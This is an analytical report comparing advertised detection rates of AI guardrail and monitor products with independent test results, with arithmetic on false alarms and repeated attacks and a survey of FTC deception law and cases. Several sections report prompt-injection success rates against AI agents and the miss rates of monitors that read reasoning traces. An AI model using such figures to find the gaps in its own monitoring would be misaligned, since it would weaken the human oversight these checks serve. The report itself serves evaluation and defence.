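In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 openly available guardrail models. The researchers, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, had four language models answer 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. They kept 5,000 of the answers, each with its "reasoning trace", the intermediate text the model wrote before answering. Each guardrail then judged the prompts, the traces and the answers.

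Average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on reasoning traces. The best-balanced results were the following.

| Text judged | Guardrail | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard 8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Final answers | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Reasoning traces | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 13.7% | 15.8% |

(PolyGuard is a guardrail model unrelated to the POLY-GUARD benchmark.) These error rates are far worse than those of the BELLS-O leaders, some of which come from the same model families. Wu and colleagues included disguised attacks in their prompts, and three language models decided by majority vote what counted as unsafe. People intervened only when no model in the majority could cite an exact passage as evidence. Some of the guardrails' errors may therefore be disagreements with these models about debatable text.

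The results for Google's ShieldGemma show why no single benchmark should be trusted on its own. In TRACE, both versions of the model erred mainly by flagging too much, with false-positive rates much higher than their miss rates. In BELLS-O, the smaller version flagged none of the 300 harmless requests and caught only 18.3% of the harmful ones. Kang and colleagues also found that it rarely flagged anything, with detection rates below 6% in most subjects. The teams probably gave the model different instructions or converted its output into a verdict in different ways, since differences between the prompts could hardly explain such opposite results. A vendor with a bad independent score is therefore as entitled to ask how the testers ran the product as a buyer is to ask how the vendor ran it.

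### Claims beside results

The table compares several advertised claims with the closest independent result for each. None of the outside teams set out to check a particular advertisement.

| Claim | Stated basis | Independent result | Did both measure the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera: "Prevent prompt injections, data leakage, and jailbreaks" | None | Missed 23 of 462 prompt injections (Waibl and colleagues) | Yes, if "prevent" means all of them |
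| Check Point: detection "above 98 percent", false positives below 0.5% | None | 95.6% and 14.4% on prompt injection (Waibl and colleagues) | Unclear, because the claim names no attacks, test or setting |
| Lakera: 97.7% "PINT Score" | Lakera's own benchmark | 95.6% of prompt injections caught (Waibl and colleagues) | No. The task is similar, but a PINT score is not a detection rate |
| Lakera: 0.01% false positives | "Production" | 20.3% of 300 ordinary requests (Waibl and colleagues) | No. One is customer traffic, the other a test at the default setting |
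| Amazon: blocks "up to 88%" of harmful text and images | None | Caught 27% to 80% of harmful texts, depending on subject (Kang and colleagues) | Partly. The test had no images and covered subjects that the claim may not |
| IBM: 86% and 85% on GuardBench | A benchmark that outsiders assembled | 93.1% of harmful requests caught, 0.3% false positives (Waibl and colleagues) | No. The tests differ, and the versions may too |
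| NeuralTrust: 92% detection, 2.3% false positives on jailbreaks | Its own test with 21,600 prompts | None in these studies | No comparison possible |

Only the first row clearly refutes a claim. Its 23 misses disprove "prevents every prompt injection" taken literally, but a good product could still have that many misses.

The second row is worse for Check Point. The false-positive rate of 14.4% is far above the claimed "below 0.5%", and the detection rate of 95.6% is below the claimed 98% even though the product seems to have run at its most sensitive default. Lowering the sensitivity to reduce false alarms would probably push detection on this material further below the claim. Check Point may have other data on which both claims hold. Until it identifies those data, the independent result is the better evidence, though only for attacks like those in the two public collections.

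IBM's result on BELLS-O, an independent evaluation, is higher than the GuardBench figures IBM advertised. The difference may be due to the tests, because BELLS-O used clear-cut requests and GuardBench may contain harder ones.

### Evidence on monitors

All five studies tested a program's verdicts on single texts or, at most, single conversations. None measured whether a monitor can find a harmful pattern across many conversations or in an agent's actions.

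The closest evidence covers only part of a monitor's job. A monitor that reads finished answers works much like an output filter, and the leading systems in BELLS-O caught 94 to 96% of harmful answers. Monitors can also use slower models, because nobody is waiting for the result. Waibl and colleagues mention that the best choice of system changes when checking can be delayed. But they did not test attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation, or agents that use other programs, which are the cases where a company would most want a monitor.

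Some monitors check a model's reasoning as well as its answer, to catch problems that don't show in the answer. Wu and colleagues report error rates for this task, which are rarely made public. The best-balanced of the 18 guardrail models they tested missed about one unsafe trace in seven (14%) and wrongly flagged about one safe trace in six. Most of the models had been trained only on prompts and answers, so a monitor designed for reasoning traces might do better. The 14% miss rate is therefore a fair estimate for a buyer who plans to reuse an existing guardrail as a monitor, but a poor one for a specialised product.

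The large AI companies also monitor their own services, but in 2025 Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to these in-house systems and knew of no public evaluation of them. Anthropic has published strong results for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules, but those results came from internal tests. BELLS-O leaves the classifiers out because Anthropic does not offer them as a separate product that other companies could install. There is thus no comparable independent figure in these studies to support either a seller's advertised detection rate for a monitor of agents or a critic's claim that monitors are useless.

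### An older case from legal research

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell AI research tools that answer legal questions from a database of cases. LexisNexis advertised that its tool delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters told customers that its tools avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested the companies' products on more than 200 legal questions and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model without access to the databases, so the vendors had reduced the problem but were far from eliminating it.

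Here, too, the claim and the test covered slightly different things. LexisNexis promises that the linked citations are real, and a link to an existing case can satisfy that promise even if the answer misdescribes the case. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it. Their definition is closer to what a lawyer needs, because a lawyer can fairly easily discover an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the argument.

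## What an error rate means over many requests and repeated attacks

A reliability percentage is easier to judge when converted to a number of events. Suppose the travel company's assistant receives a million requests a month, and one in a thousand is hostile. The company has bought a detector advertised as catching 98% of hostile requests and wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless ones.

Of the one million requests, 1,000 are hostile and 999,000 are harmless. The detector catches 980 of the hostile requests and misses 20. It also flags 0.5% of the harmless requests, or 4,995. Only 980 of the 5,975 requests it flags are hostile, a precision of about 16%.

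The month looks very different at the rates that Waibl and colleagues measured for Lakera Guard on prompt injection.

| In one month | 98% detection, 0.5% false positives | 95.6% detection, 14.4% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 980 | 956 |
| Attacks missed | 20 | 44 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 143,856 |
| Precision | 16.4% | 0.7% |

Nearly all of the drop in precision comes from the higher false-positive rate. If only the detection rate changed, precision would fall from 16.4% to 16.1%. In this example, raising the detection rate by one percentage point catches 10 more attacks a month, while raising the false-positive rate by one point adds 9,990 false alarms.

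Each false alarm blocks a customer or, if the product is a monitor, makes someone review a harmless message. At two minutes per review, the false alarms in the first column take about 200 hours a month. Those in the second take about 4,800 hours, the work of about 30 full-time employees.

### Rare attacks and precision

Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson expected staff who saw mostly false alarms to soon learn to ignore every alarm.

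The problem doesn't show up in tests of AI safety products because attacks make up so much of the test data. On a test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless requests, the travel company's detector would have a precision of 99.5%. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, the share was 88%.

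Shire and Kim's detector has an F1 above 98%. They calculated that its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, would be 89% if one input in ten were an attack and 7% if one in a thousand were.

Monitors have the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a Meta monitor that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. It separated hijacked sessions from clean ones well, with an AUC of 0.930. But when it ran on an openly available model, fewer than one in ten of its alerts would be correct if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

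These calculations assume that a test's false-positive rate also holds for the buyer's traffic. One of Shire and Kim's detectors flagged 37% of the harmless security-related prompts from one public collection, 18% from a second and 5% from a third. In Abbasi and colleagues' study, changing only the mix of harmless sessions raised one detector's precision from 3.9% to 11.7%. The figure of 143,856 false alarms is therefore only an example and does not predict how many a particular company would see.

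A detector with low precision can still be useful. With the advertised rates, the travel company's staff would find 980 attacks by reading 5,975 messages instead of a million. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of requests. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests ask to change payment details, and 500 of those are attacks. On these requests, the same detector would raise about 48 false alarms and 490 correct ones, a precision of 91%.

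### Repeated attempts

A miss rate describes a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If a detector misses each attempt with probability m, and the attempts are independent, it catches all k attempts with probability (1 − m)^k. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore 1 − (1 − m)^k. With a miss rate of 2%, that chance exceeds 50% at 35 attempts and 95% at 149.

Real attempts are not independent, and published results for prompt injections against Anthropic's Claude models show how far off the formula can be. These results measure whether the model obeyed the injection, not whether a filter missed it, but the arithmetic is the same. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's July 2026 system card, or safety report, gives those for Opus 5.

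| Model and task | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, security benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, security benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The attackers did worse than the formula predicts because successes cluster. In the Opus 5 test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, 14 times the average. All 200 attempts in each of the other scenarios failed.

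Clustering can also help an attacker. A 2% miss rate might mean that 2% of attack types work every time. Repeating a failed attack would then be pointless, but anyone who learned of a working one could reuse it without limit. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

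Anthropic notes that failed attempts can also reveal an attacker. If the travel company suspended accounts after three flagged messages, an attacker with one account would have a 5.9% chance of getting a message through first (1 − 0.98³), assuming independent attempts. Suspensions would not stop someone who can easily open new accounts, and they would punish innocent customers who upload documents containing injections.

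### Tests without a single failure

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 environments, with 10 attempts in each. No attack succeeded with its strongest safeguards on. This result does not establish that the failure rate is zero, though The Decoder covered it under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, and it is approximately 3/n. A product that passes 300 tests without a failure could therefore still fail 1% of the time, which would mean 10 missed attacks a month for the travel company. (Waibl and colleagues' slightly higher bound of 1.3% for 300 clean prompts fits a two-sided interval, which is more cautious.)

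For 129 clean environments, the bound is about 2.3%. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower it to 0.23%, but attempts in the same environment are too alike to count as separate tests.

The bound holds only if the tests are independent random draws from the situations the buyer will face. Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes a public challenge to extract secrets from an assistant by emailing it. All 6,000 attempts failed, which gives a bound of 0.05%. But those attempts all targeted one assistant with one set of instructions, and many may have used similar tricks. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, and 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against that model when it operated a graphical interface. The challenge is good evidence about that email assistant but little evidence about the same model in another job.

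### Two filters in a row

A seller may argue that two filters that each miss 2% of attacks together miss only 0.04% (2% × 2%), but this is correct only if the filters' errors are independent. In that case, the travel company would miss one attack every two or three months instead of 20 a month. If the same attacks defeat both filters, the pair still misses 2%.

Filters trained on similar examples are likely to miss the same attacks. Goehausen and Sousa report only moderate agreement between the classifiers in their detector, and take this as a sign that each adds information. However, their measure covers all verdicts, right and wrong, so it does not show how often two classifiers miss the same attack.

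Anthropic says the two layers in its strongest safeguards "fail independently", because one checks the data coming in and the other checks the actions going out. Placing them at different points should reduce shared failures, but the browser results include only the combined rate, so they cannot confirm independence. The value of a layer can also vary. In Anthropic's other tests, adding the check on incoming data cut successful attacks by about two-thirds in coding tasks but made no measurable difference in one of the computer-use tests.

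A buyer does not need to assume that layers fail independently if someone has tested them together. According to VentureBeat, Meta's AlignmentCheck and a second detector together reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%.

The model's own resistance to attacks is another layer of protection, and in one study it was roughly independent of the filter. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that 39% to 44% of the attacks missed by two widely used detectors worked on the target model, compared with 37% to 46% of those the detectors caught. The detectors were no better at catching attacks that worked than attacks that would have failed anyway. If the same held for the travel company, about 8 of its 20 missed attacks would succeed.

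A second filter also adds false alarms. If the travel company's assistant blocked whatever either filter flagged, and the filters' false alarms were independent, it would wrongly block 9,965 requests a month instead of 4,995.

### Whether 99% is enough

A common objection to probabilistic claims is that 99% is not good enough for security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. A seller's own results can support this objection. Anthropic measured a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk.

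But whether a given percentage is sufficient depends on how much harm a miss does, what each attempt costs the attacker, and what other protections exist. Two versions of the travel assistant illustrate this. Both use invented costs and an assumed 40% success rate for missed attacks.

In the low-stakes version, the assistant only answers questions about luggage and check-in times. A successful attack makes it write something rude, which costs the company $20 in staff time. With the advertised detector, 8 attacks succeed each month and cost $160. The 4,995 false alarms cost about $2,500 if each leads to a 50-cent support chat. The company would be better off with a more lenient setting that has 90% detection and 0.1% false positives. Although 40 attacks would then succeed, the total cost would fall from about $2,660 to $1,300.

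In the high-stakes version, the assistant can send refunds to any bank account, and a successful attack steals $1,000. Each attempt costs the attacker 10 cents and has a 0.8% chance of success (2% × 40%). If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 125 attempts on average, which cost $12.50 in total. Profits that large would also attract more attackers, so the company could not count on only 1,000 hostile requests a month. Raising detection to 99.9% would increase the average cost to $250, which still leaves a profit of $750.

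A better filter is therefore not enough in the second case. The company could instead set a hard limit that allows refunds only to the card that paid for the booking. An attacker who got past the filter could still cancel a stranger's flight, but could not collect the money.

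## United States law on reliability claims and the AI cases so far

A buyer whose guardrail misses more attacks than advertised may have a contract that guarantees no detection rate, as with Check Point's terms, but advertising law applies regardless of the contract. The main American statute is the Federal Trade Commission Act, whose Section 5 prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against AI companies under the same rules it developed in cases about mouthwash, television antennas and weight-loss products.

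### The three-part test for deception

The FTC (1983) explained its approach in a letter to Congress, the Policy Statement on Deception. The test comes down to three questions:

1. What does the advertisement as a whole convey to a reasonable member of its audience?
2. Is that message false, or otherwise likely to mislead?
3. Is it likely to affect the decision to buy?

The FTC considers what an advertisement implies as well as what it states, and it takes the audience's expertise into account. It judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what a doctor would understand, so a guardrail vendor can argue that security engineers know no filter catches everything. But if reasonable readers could take an advertisement in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The vendor's argument is also weaker because some guardrail buyers have no security engineers.

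The FTC does not have to show that an advertisement actually deceived anyone. A seller can mislead by omission, for example by advertising a detection rate from a setting that no customer uses. But the FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would help buyers. A vendor therefore has to publish its false-positive rate or the source of its test data only if its claim would mislead buyers without them.

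The third question is usually easy to answer for a safety product because the FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers, and presumes the same of information about a product's safety or effectiveness.

The FTC hesitates to act against sellers of cheap, frequently bought products that buyers can easily judge, because those sellers depend on repeat business. Guardrails do not fit this description well, since a buyer may never find out about the attacks that got through.

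### The evidence a seller must already have

An advertising claim can be unlawful even if it is true. In a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer, the FTC warned that advertisers need a reasonable basis for a claim before they make it, "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true", as quoted in the law review article *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*. A vendor that advertises a guess that its filter catches 98% of attacks has broken this rule, even if a later test confirms the figure.

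The FTC (1984) explained its reasoning in a second policy statement, on substantiation. A seller who makes an objective claim implies that there is evidence for it, and buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. The amount of evidence needed depends on six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors, which might apply to an advertised detection rate as follows.

| Pfizer factor | Application to a guardrail's detection rate |
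|---|---|
| Type of claim | A specific number that many buyers cannot check |
| Product | Security software that protects other systems |
| Consequences of a false claim | Successful attacks on buyers who relied on the number |
| Benefits of a truthful claim | Buyers can compare products |
| Cost of producing the evidence | Fairly low, because a vendor can run thousands of prompts through its own software |
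| What experts in the field consider reasonable | A false-positive rate at the same threshold, and test data kept apart from training data |

Most of these considerations are reasons to require a proper test. Testing a claim about adaptive attackers would cost more, because the vendor would have to pay skilled people to attack the product.

A stricter rule applies when an advertisement cites evidence. A seller who writes "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least the evidence claimed. The rule also applies when an advertisement only implies a certain kind of evidence. A figure as exact as "99.8%" arguably implies that somebody measured it, so a vendor with only an engineer's estimate would not have enough evidence.

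The FTC can consider evidence that a seller obtains after making the claim, but only for limited purposes, such as deciding whether a case is worth bringing. If the later evidence proves the claim true, the FTC often considers a complaint inappropriate. A vendor that advertised 98% without testing and later reached 98% in an independent study would still have broken the rule, but the FTC would probably not bring a case.

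### Puffery and fine print

The FTC generally does not pursue puffery or subjective claims about things like taste or appearance. Lakera's phrase "world's most advanced prompt defense solution" is probably puffery when it stands alone, because no measurement could prove or disprove "advanced".

Context can change how buyers understand such phrases. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC rejected the argument because the phrase made the company's other, grossly exaggerated claims more believable. By similar reasoning, a superlative beside a detection rate could suggest that no competitor has a better rate, and the seller would need evidence for that claim.

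Lakera attributes the opinion "the most accurate and robust in the market" to its customers. The FTC also generally does not pursue opinions if buyers understand whose they are and how far they can be trusted, but it can act if the person quoted doesn't honestly hold the opinion or if buyers would reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

Fine print can explain a claim but often cannot correct a false one. The FTC warns that accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because some readers only glance at the headline. Routine disclaimers may not be enough either. A seller who gets a buyer's attention with a deceptive advertisement may have broken the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. A vendor therefore cannot count on cautious wording in its manual or an "as is" clause in its contract to excuse a misleading slogan on its home page.

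A clear qualification beside the claim is more useful because it changes what the advertisement conveys. A vendor that advertises "98% of 2,000 published jailbreak prompts" needs much less evidence than one that advertises "98% of jailbreaks".

### Two advertisements for one guardrail

Suppose the maker of ShieldBot runs one test before launch, with 2,000 published jailbreak prompts and a set of ordinary customer messages.

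| Setting | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 1,960 (98%) | 15% |
| Default, which customers get | 1,600 (80%) | 1% |

The company considers two advertisements. One reads "ShieldBot stops every jailbreak," with a footnote that performance may vary. The other reads "Tests prove ShieldBot catches 98% of jailbreaks."

"Every jailbreak" is false if taken literally, since the filter missed 400 in the company's own test at the default setting. The FTC would have good grounds to treat the sentence as a factual claim because a test can show whether a filter stopped a jailbreak, though the company might argue that "every" is puffery and that its customers know better. Even a buyer who took "every" to mean "nearly every" would be wrong, because the product misses one in five. The footnote would not help the company, because it does not suggest that the filter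 misses anywhere near that many.

Even a perfect test would not have supported the claim. With no misses in 2,000 prompts, the true miss rate could still be about 0.15%, and the result would apply only to published jailbreaks. With that result, the company could truthfully have advertised that ShieldBot "caught all 2,000 published jailbreaks in our test".

The second advertisement is literally true, because a test did produce 98%, but it is probably still deceptive. A reasonable buyer would assume the company tested the product as sold, and the result at that setting was 80%. The company could fix this by advertising the 80% and the 1% together, or by naming the strictest setting and giving both of its error rates.

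The case is harder if the company ships ShieldBot at the strictest setting. The 98% then describes what customers get, and the advertisement omits only the 15% false-positive rate. Whether this is deceptive depends on what buyers assume about false alarms when they read a detection rate. The FTC can sometimes presume what buyers assume, but in other cases it needs evidence, such as a survey. A company can avoid the dispute by printing both numbers.

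### Four settlements over reliability claims

The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken or is breaking the law. The company can settle by accepting a consent order, which restricts its future conduct without a ruling on whether the allegations are true. Each violation of a final order can cost the company up to $53,088, according to the FTC. The FTC settled three of the following cases, and the Texas attorney general settled the one against Pieces Technologies.

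| Seller and product | Advertised claim | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | "98 percent" accuracy | About 53% on non-academic text written by AI | No claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence (August 2025) |
| Evolv, weapons scanners | Detects weapons and ignores harmless belongings | Scanners in schools missed weapons and flagged harmless items | No unsupported claims about detection, and some schools could cancel their contracts (November 2024) |
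| IntelliVision, facial recognition | "Zero gender or racial bias" | The company lacked the evidence | No misrepresentations about accuracy or bias (January 2025) |
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of patient records | Fewer than 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 | The rate was probably inaccurate | Pieces must explain how it defines and calculates such rates (September 2024) |

The Workado case is the closest precedent for an advertised percentage. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed that its AI content detector was over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that Workado's model had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing, while its customers mostly submitted marketing content. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles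 FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the training data consisted only of academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT.

In Liu's tests, the guardrail PIGuard did far better on injections related to its training data than in simulated office tasks. A vendor that used the better result to sell protection for office agents would be in much the same position as Workado.

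The FTC was imprecise about the 53%. Its announcement of the case gives 53% as the accuracy of Workado's product on "general-purpose content", and an official said at the time that the product "did no better than a coin toss". In the FTC's longer analysis, 53% is a detection rate, the share of AI-written text that the product correctly identified. A detector with that rate that never wrongly flagged human writing would be 76.5% accurate on an even mix of the two, much better than a coin toss. The 98% claim fails on either reading, because 76.5% is the most that such a detector could score on that mix.

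The FTC approved the final order by a 3–0 vote, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) dates to August 28, 2025. The version that the FTC published for comment requires Workado to have evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness" and to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. "Timeliness" would be hard to meet for guardrails, because AWS and Check Point update the models behind theirs without waiting for customers. None of the order's nine provisions requires a payment.

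Evolv's weapons scanner is the product most like a guardrail, because both have to find a few threats among many harmless items, at a sensitivity that the customer can change. The FTC alleged in its complaint that Evolv's scanners missed a seven-inch knife that somebody brought into a school and used to stab a student, and that raising the sensitivity afterwards pushed the false-alarm rate to 50%. A seller who promises to detect weapons and ignore harmless items needs evidence that the product can do both at the same setting.

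IntelliVision made the absolute claim that its software had zero bias. The company advertised that it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people. "Zero bias" would mean identical error rates for every group, but a test can only show that any differences are too small for it to detect.

In the Pieces case, the agency applied a state law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces, which sold its software to hospitals, denied wrongdoing. By the 3/n approximation for a test without failures, supporting its advertised rate would have required checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe hallucinations. The rate also depends on which errors count as "severe", so the settlement's requirement to publish the definition is useful to hospitals even if the rate stays the same.

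These settlements are evidence of what regulators object to, but they are not court findings that the products failed. A federal court was involved in the Evolv case, but the parties agreed on the order without a trial.

As of early December 2026, neither the FTC nor any state is known to have taken public action against a seller of guardrails or monitors for language models. This does not mean that regulators have examined the industry's claims and accepted them. The FTC announced in 1984 that it would rarely make a substantiation investigation public before completing it, so an undisclosed inquiry could be under way.

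### Business customers and resellers

Guardrail vendors sell to organisations, and the FTC increasingly brings AI cases over claims made to businesses. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases since 2024 over exaggerated claims about AI, which lawyers call "AI washing". Seven of the latest eight involved claims to businesses. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen such cases in 2025 alone, so the two law firms must define them differently. Both point to the same trend, and Fleischaker stresses that sellers need the same evidence for a claim to a sophisticated company as for one to a consumer.

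The standard of evidence may be the same, but the audience's expertise affects what an advertisement conveys. That could help a vendor defend the slogan "Stop AI Attacks", but not an unexplained claim of "99.8% Detection Accuracy".

Many of the recent business cases concern far cruder deception than a doubtful detection rate. In May 2026, the FTC announced a case against CMG Media and two smaller marketing firms over a service called "Active Listening". The firms allegedly told small businesses that the service targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices. The FTC alleged that no such tool existed and that the firms were reselling email lists. The case offers little guidance on how the FTC would treat a guardrail that works, but less well than its seller claims. The Evolv and IntelliVision cases are better precedents because those companies sold working products.

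The CMG case matters more to vendors that sell through partners. The FTC accused the two smaller firms of giving CMG the marketing material it used to mislead its customers. Lawyers call this providing the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. If ShieldBot's maker gave a cloud reseller a slide reading "stops every jailbreak", the maker could be liable for the slide even though the reseller showed it to the customer.

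The FTC has recently narrowed this kind of liability. In December 2025, it set aside its 2024 consent order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). The commission held that a tool is not unlawful merely because customers could use it to deceive people. ShieldBot's maker would therefore probably not be liable if a travel company that bought the product decided on its own to tell passengers that its assistant was impossible to hack.

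The Rytr decision followed a White House plan directing the FTC to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". DiResta describes the result as a dual approach, in which the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but continues to pursue false statements about them. The final Workado order and the CMG case both came after the plan, so vendors have no reason to think that reliability claims are now safe from FTC action.

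The FTC's financial leverage is limited. DLA Piper explains that when a complaint alleges only violations of the FTC Act, the commission must win a final administrative order before it can sue for money in federal court. CMG and its partners did agree to pay $930,000 in total, but as part of a settlement. A vendor with no earlier order against it may therefore risk little more than legal costs, bad publicity and years of restrictions on its advertising.

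### Competitors, investors and self-regulation

Competitors are often better placed than regulators to notice a doubtful claim. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets a company sue a rival whose false or misleading advertising harms its business. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited these suits to companies with a commercial interest in their reputation or sales, and explained that a buyer, even a business, can't sue under the Act merely because a product was disappointing.

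A competitor generally has to prove that a claim is false or misleading, so ShieldBot's rival could not win simply by pointing out that no published test supports the "98%" figure. If the advertisement says "tests prove", however, the rival can win by showing that the tests do not support the claim. NeuralTrust ran its own prompts through the Amazon and Microsoft products, which is the kind of evidence such a suit would need, but a defendant could argue that the prompts favour NeuralTrust.

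Puffery is a defence under the Lanham Act too. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the slogan was puffery by itself but became misleading next to advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not proved that the comparison affected what customers bought. Guardrail vendors that put superlatives beside comparison tables similarly combine vague praise with specific claims.

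Challenging a claim before the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the advertising industry's self-regulatory system, is usually cheaper than going to court. The NAD reviews national advertising for accuracy and expects the advertiser to produce the evidence, so a competitor can challenge an unsupported number more easily there than in court. Its decisions have no legal force and do not bind the FTC, though Fleischaker notes that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers use the public record of them. In AI advertising, the NAD has objected to features that were not yet available, demonstrations that the product could not consistently repeat, and productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements.

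The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought cases since 2024 against investment advisers that misrepresented their use of AI. Shareholders have also filed several class actions in 2026 accusing public companies and their executives of securities fraud over AI claims. They have to show that a statement misled them about the company. That would be easier to show about a start-up with one product than about Amazon, where a wrong figure for a single guardrail is unlikely to affect the share price.

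### The 2026 proposal and filtered answers

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which concerns AI outputs more than advertised numbers. President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs of AI models" (FTC, 2026). The commission reasons that AI companies have led customers to expect the best answer their systems can give, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another goal may be deceiving them.

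Guardrails change or block outputs, so the proposal could affect the companies that use them. However, much of what guardrails do appears to be exempt. According to ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the FTC exempts cybersecurity measures and measures that curtail speech the First Amendment does not protect. A filter that blocks prompt injections should fall under the cybersecurity exemption.

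The exemptions do not clearly cover a filter that suppresses lawful speech. Suppose the travel company's output filter removes accurate but unflattering information about an airline. If the traveller sees a notice that the assistant cannot discuss the subject, it is hard to argue that the company passed this off as its best answer. If the filter instead rewrites the answer to sound favourable without telling the traveller, the company's conduct is much closer to what the FTC describes.

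The company could protect itself by disclosing the practice, but a line in its terms of service would not be enough. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the further a system departs from users' expectations, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

In its proposal, the FTC does not object to wrong answers that result from the limits of the technology. But as DiResta points out, a company may still deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. This is the ordinary rule on deception, so it would apply to an advertised hallucination rate even if the FTC dropped the proposal.

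Critics argue that the FTC is confusing a company's claims about its product with what the product outputs. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), three advocacy groups say that Section 5 covers what a company tells customers about its product but does not authorise the FTC to judge the accuracy of what a chatbot writes. They cite the Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv cases as proper uses of the law, because each concerned a claim about what a product could do. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute shares the FTC's concern about conflicting state laws but warns against "algorithmic speech policing".

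ZwillGen objects on more technical grounds that developers shape a model's answers at every stage of training, so there is no unsteered version to compare them with, and that many questions have no single best answer. ZwillGen asked three leading chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century and got three different lists, none plainly wrong. It thinks the FTC should ask what a company claims about its system and whether the company has evidence for those claims.

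The critics therefore support the part of the law that matters most for guardrail advertising. The three groups consider today's benchmarks too flawed for the government to require companies to publish scores. But they think developers could use benchmark results as evidence for claims they choose to make, though the results would still have to match the claims.

The FTC's policy statement was still a proposal in mid-August 2026 and has little legal weight so far. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as the FTC's least binding tool and notes that all but one of the examples in the proposed statement are hypothetical.

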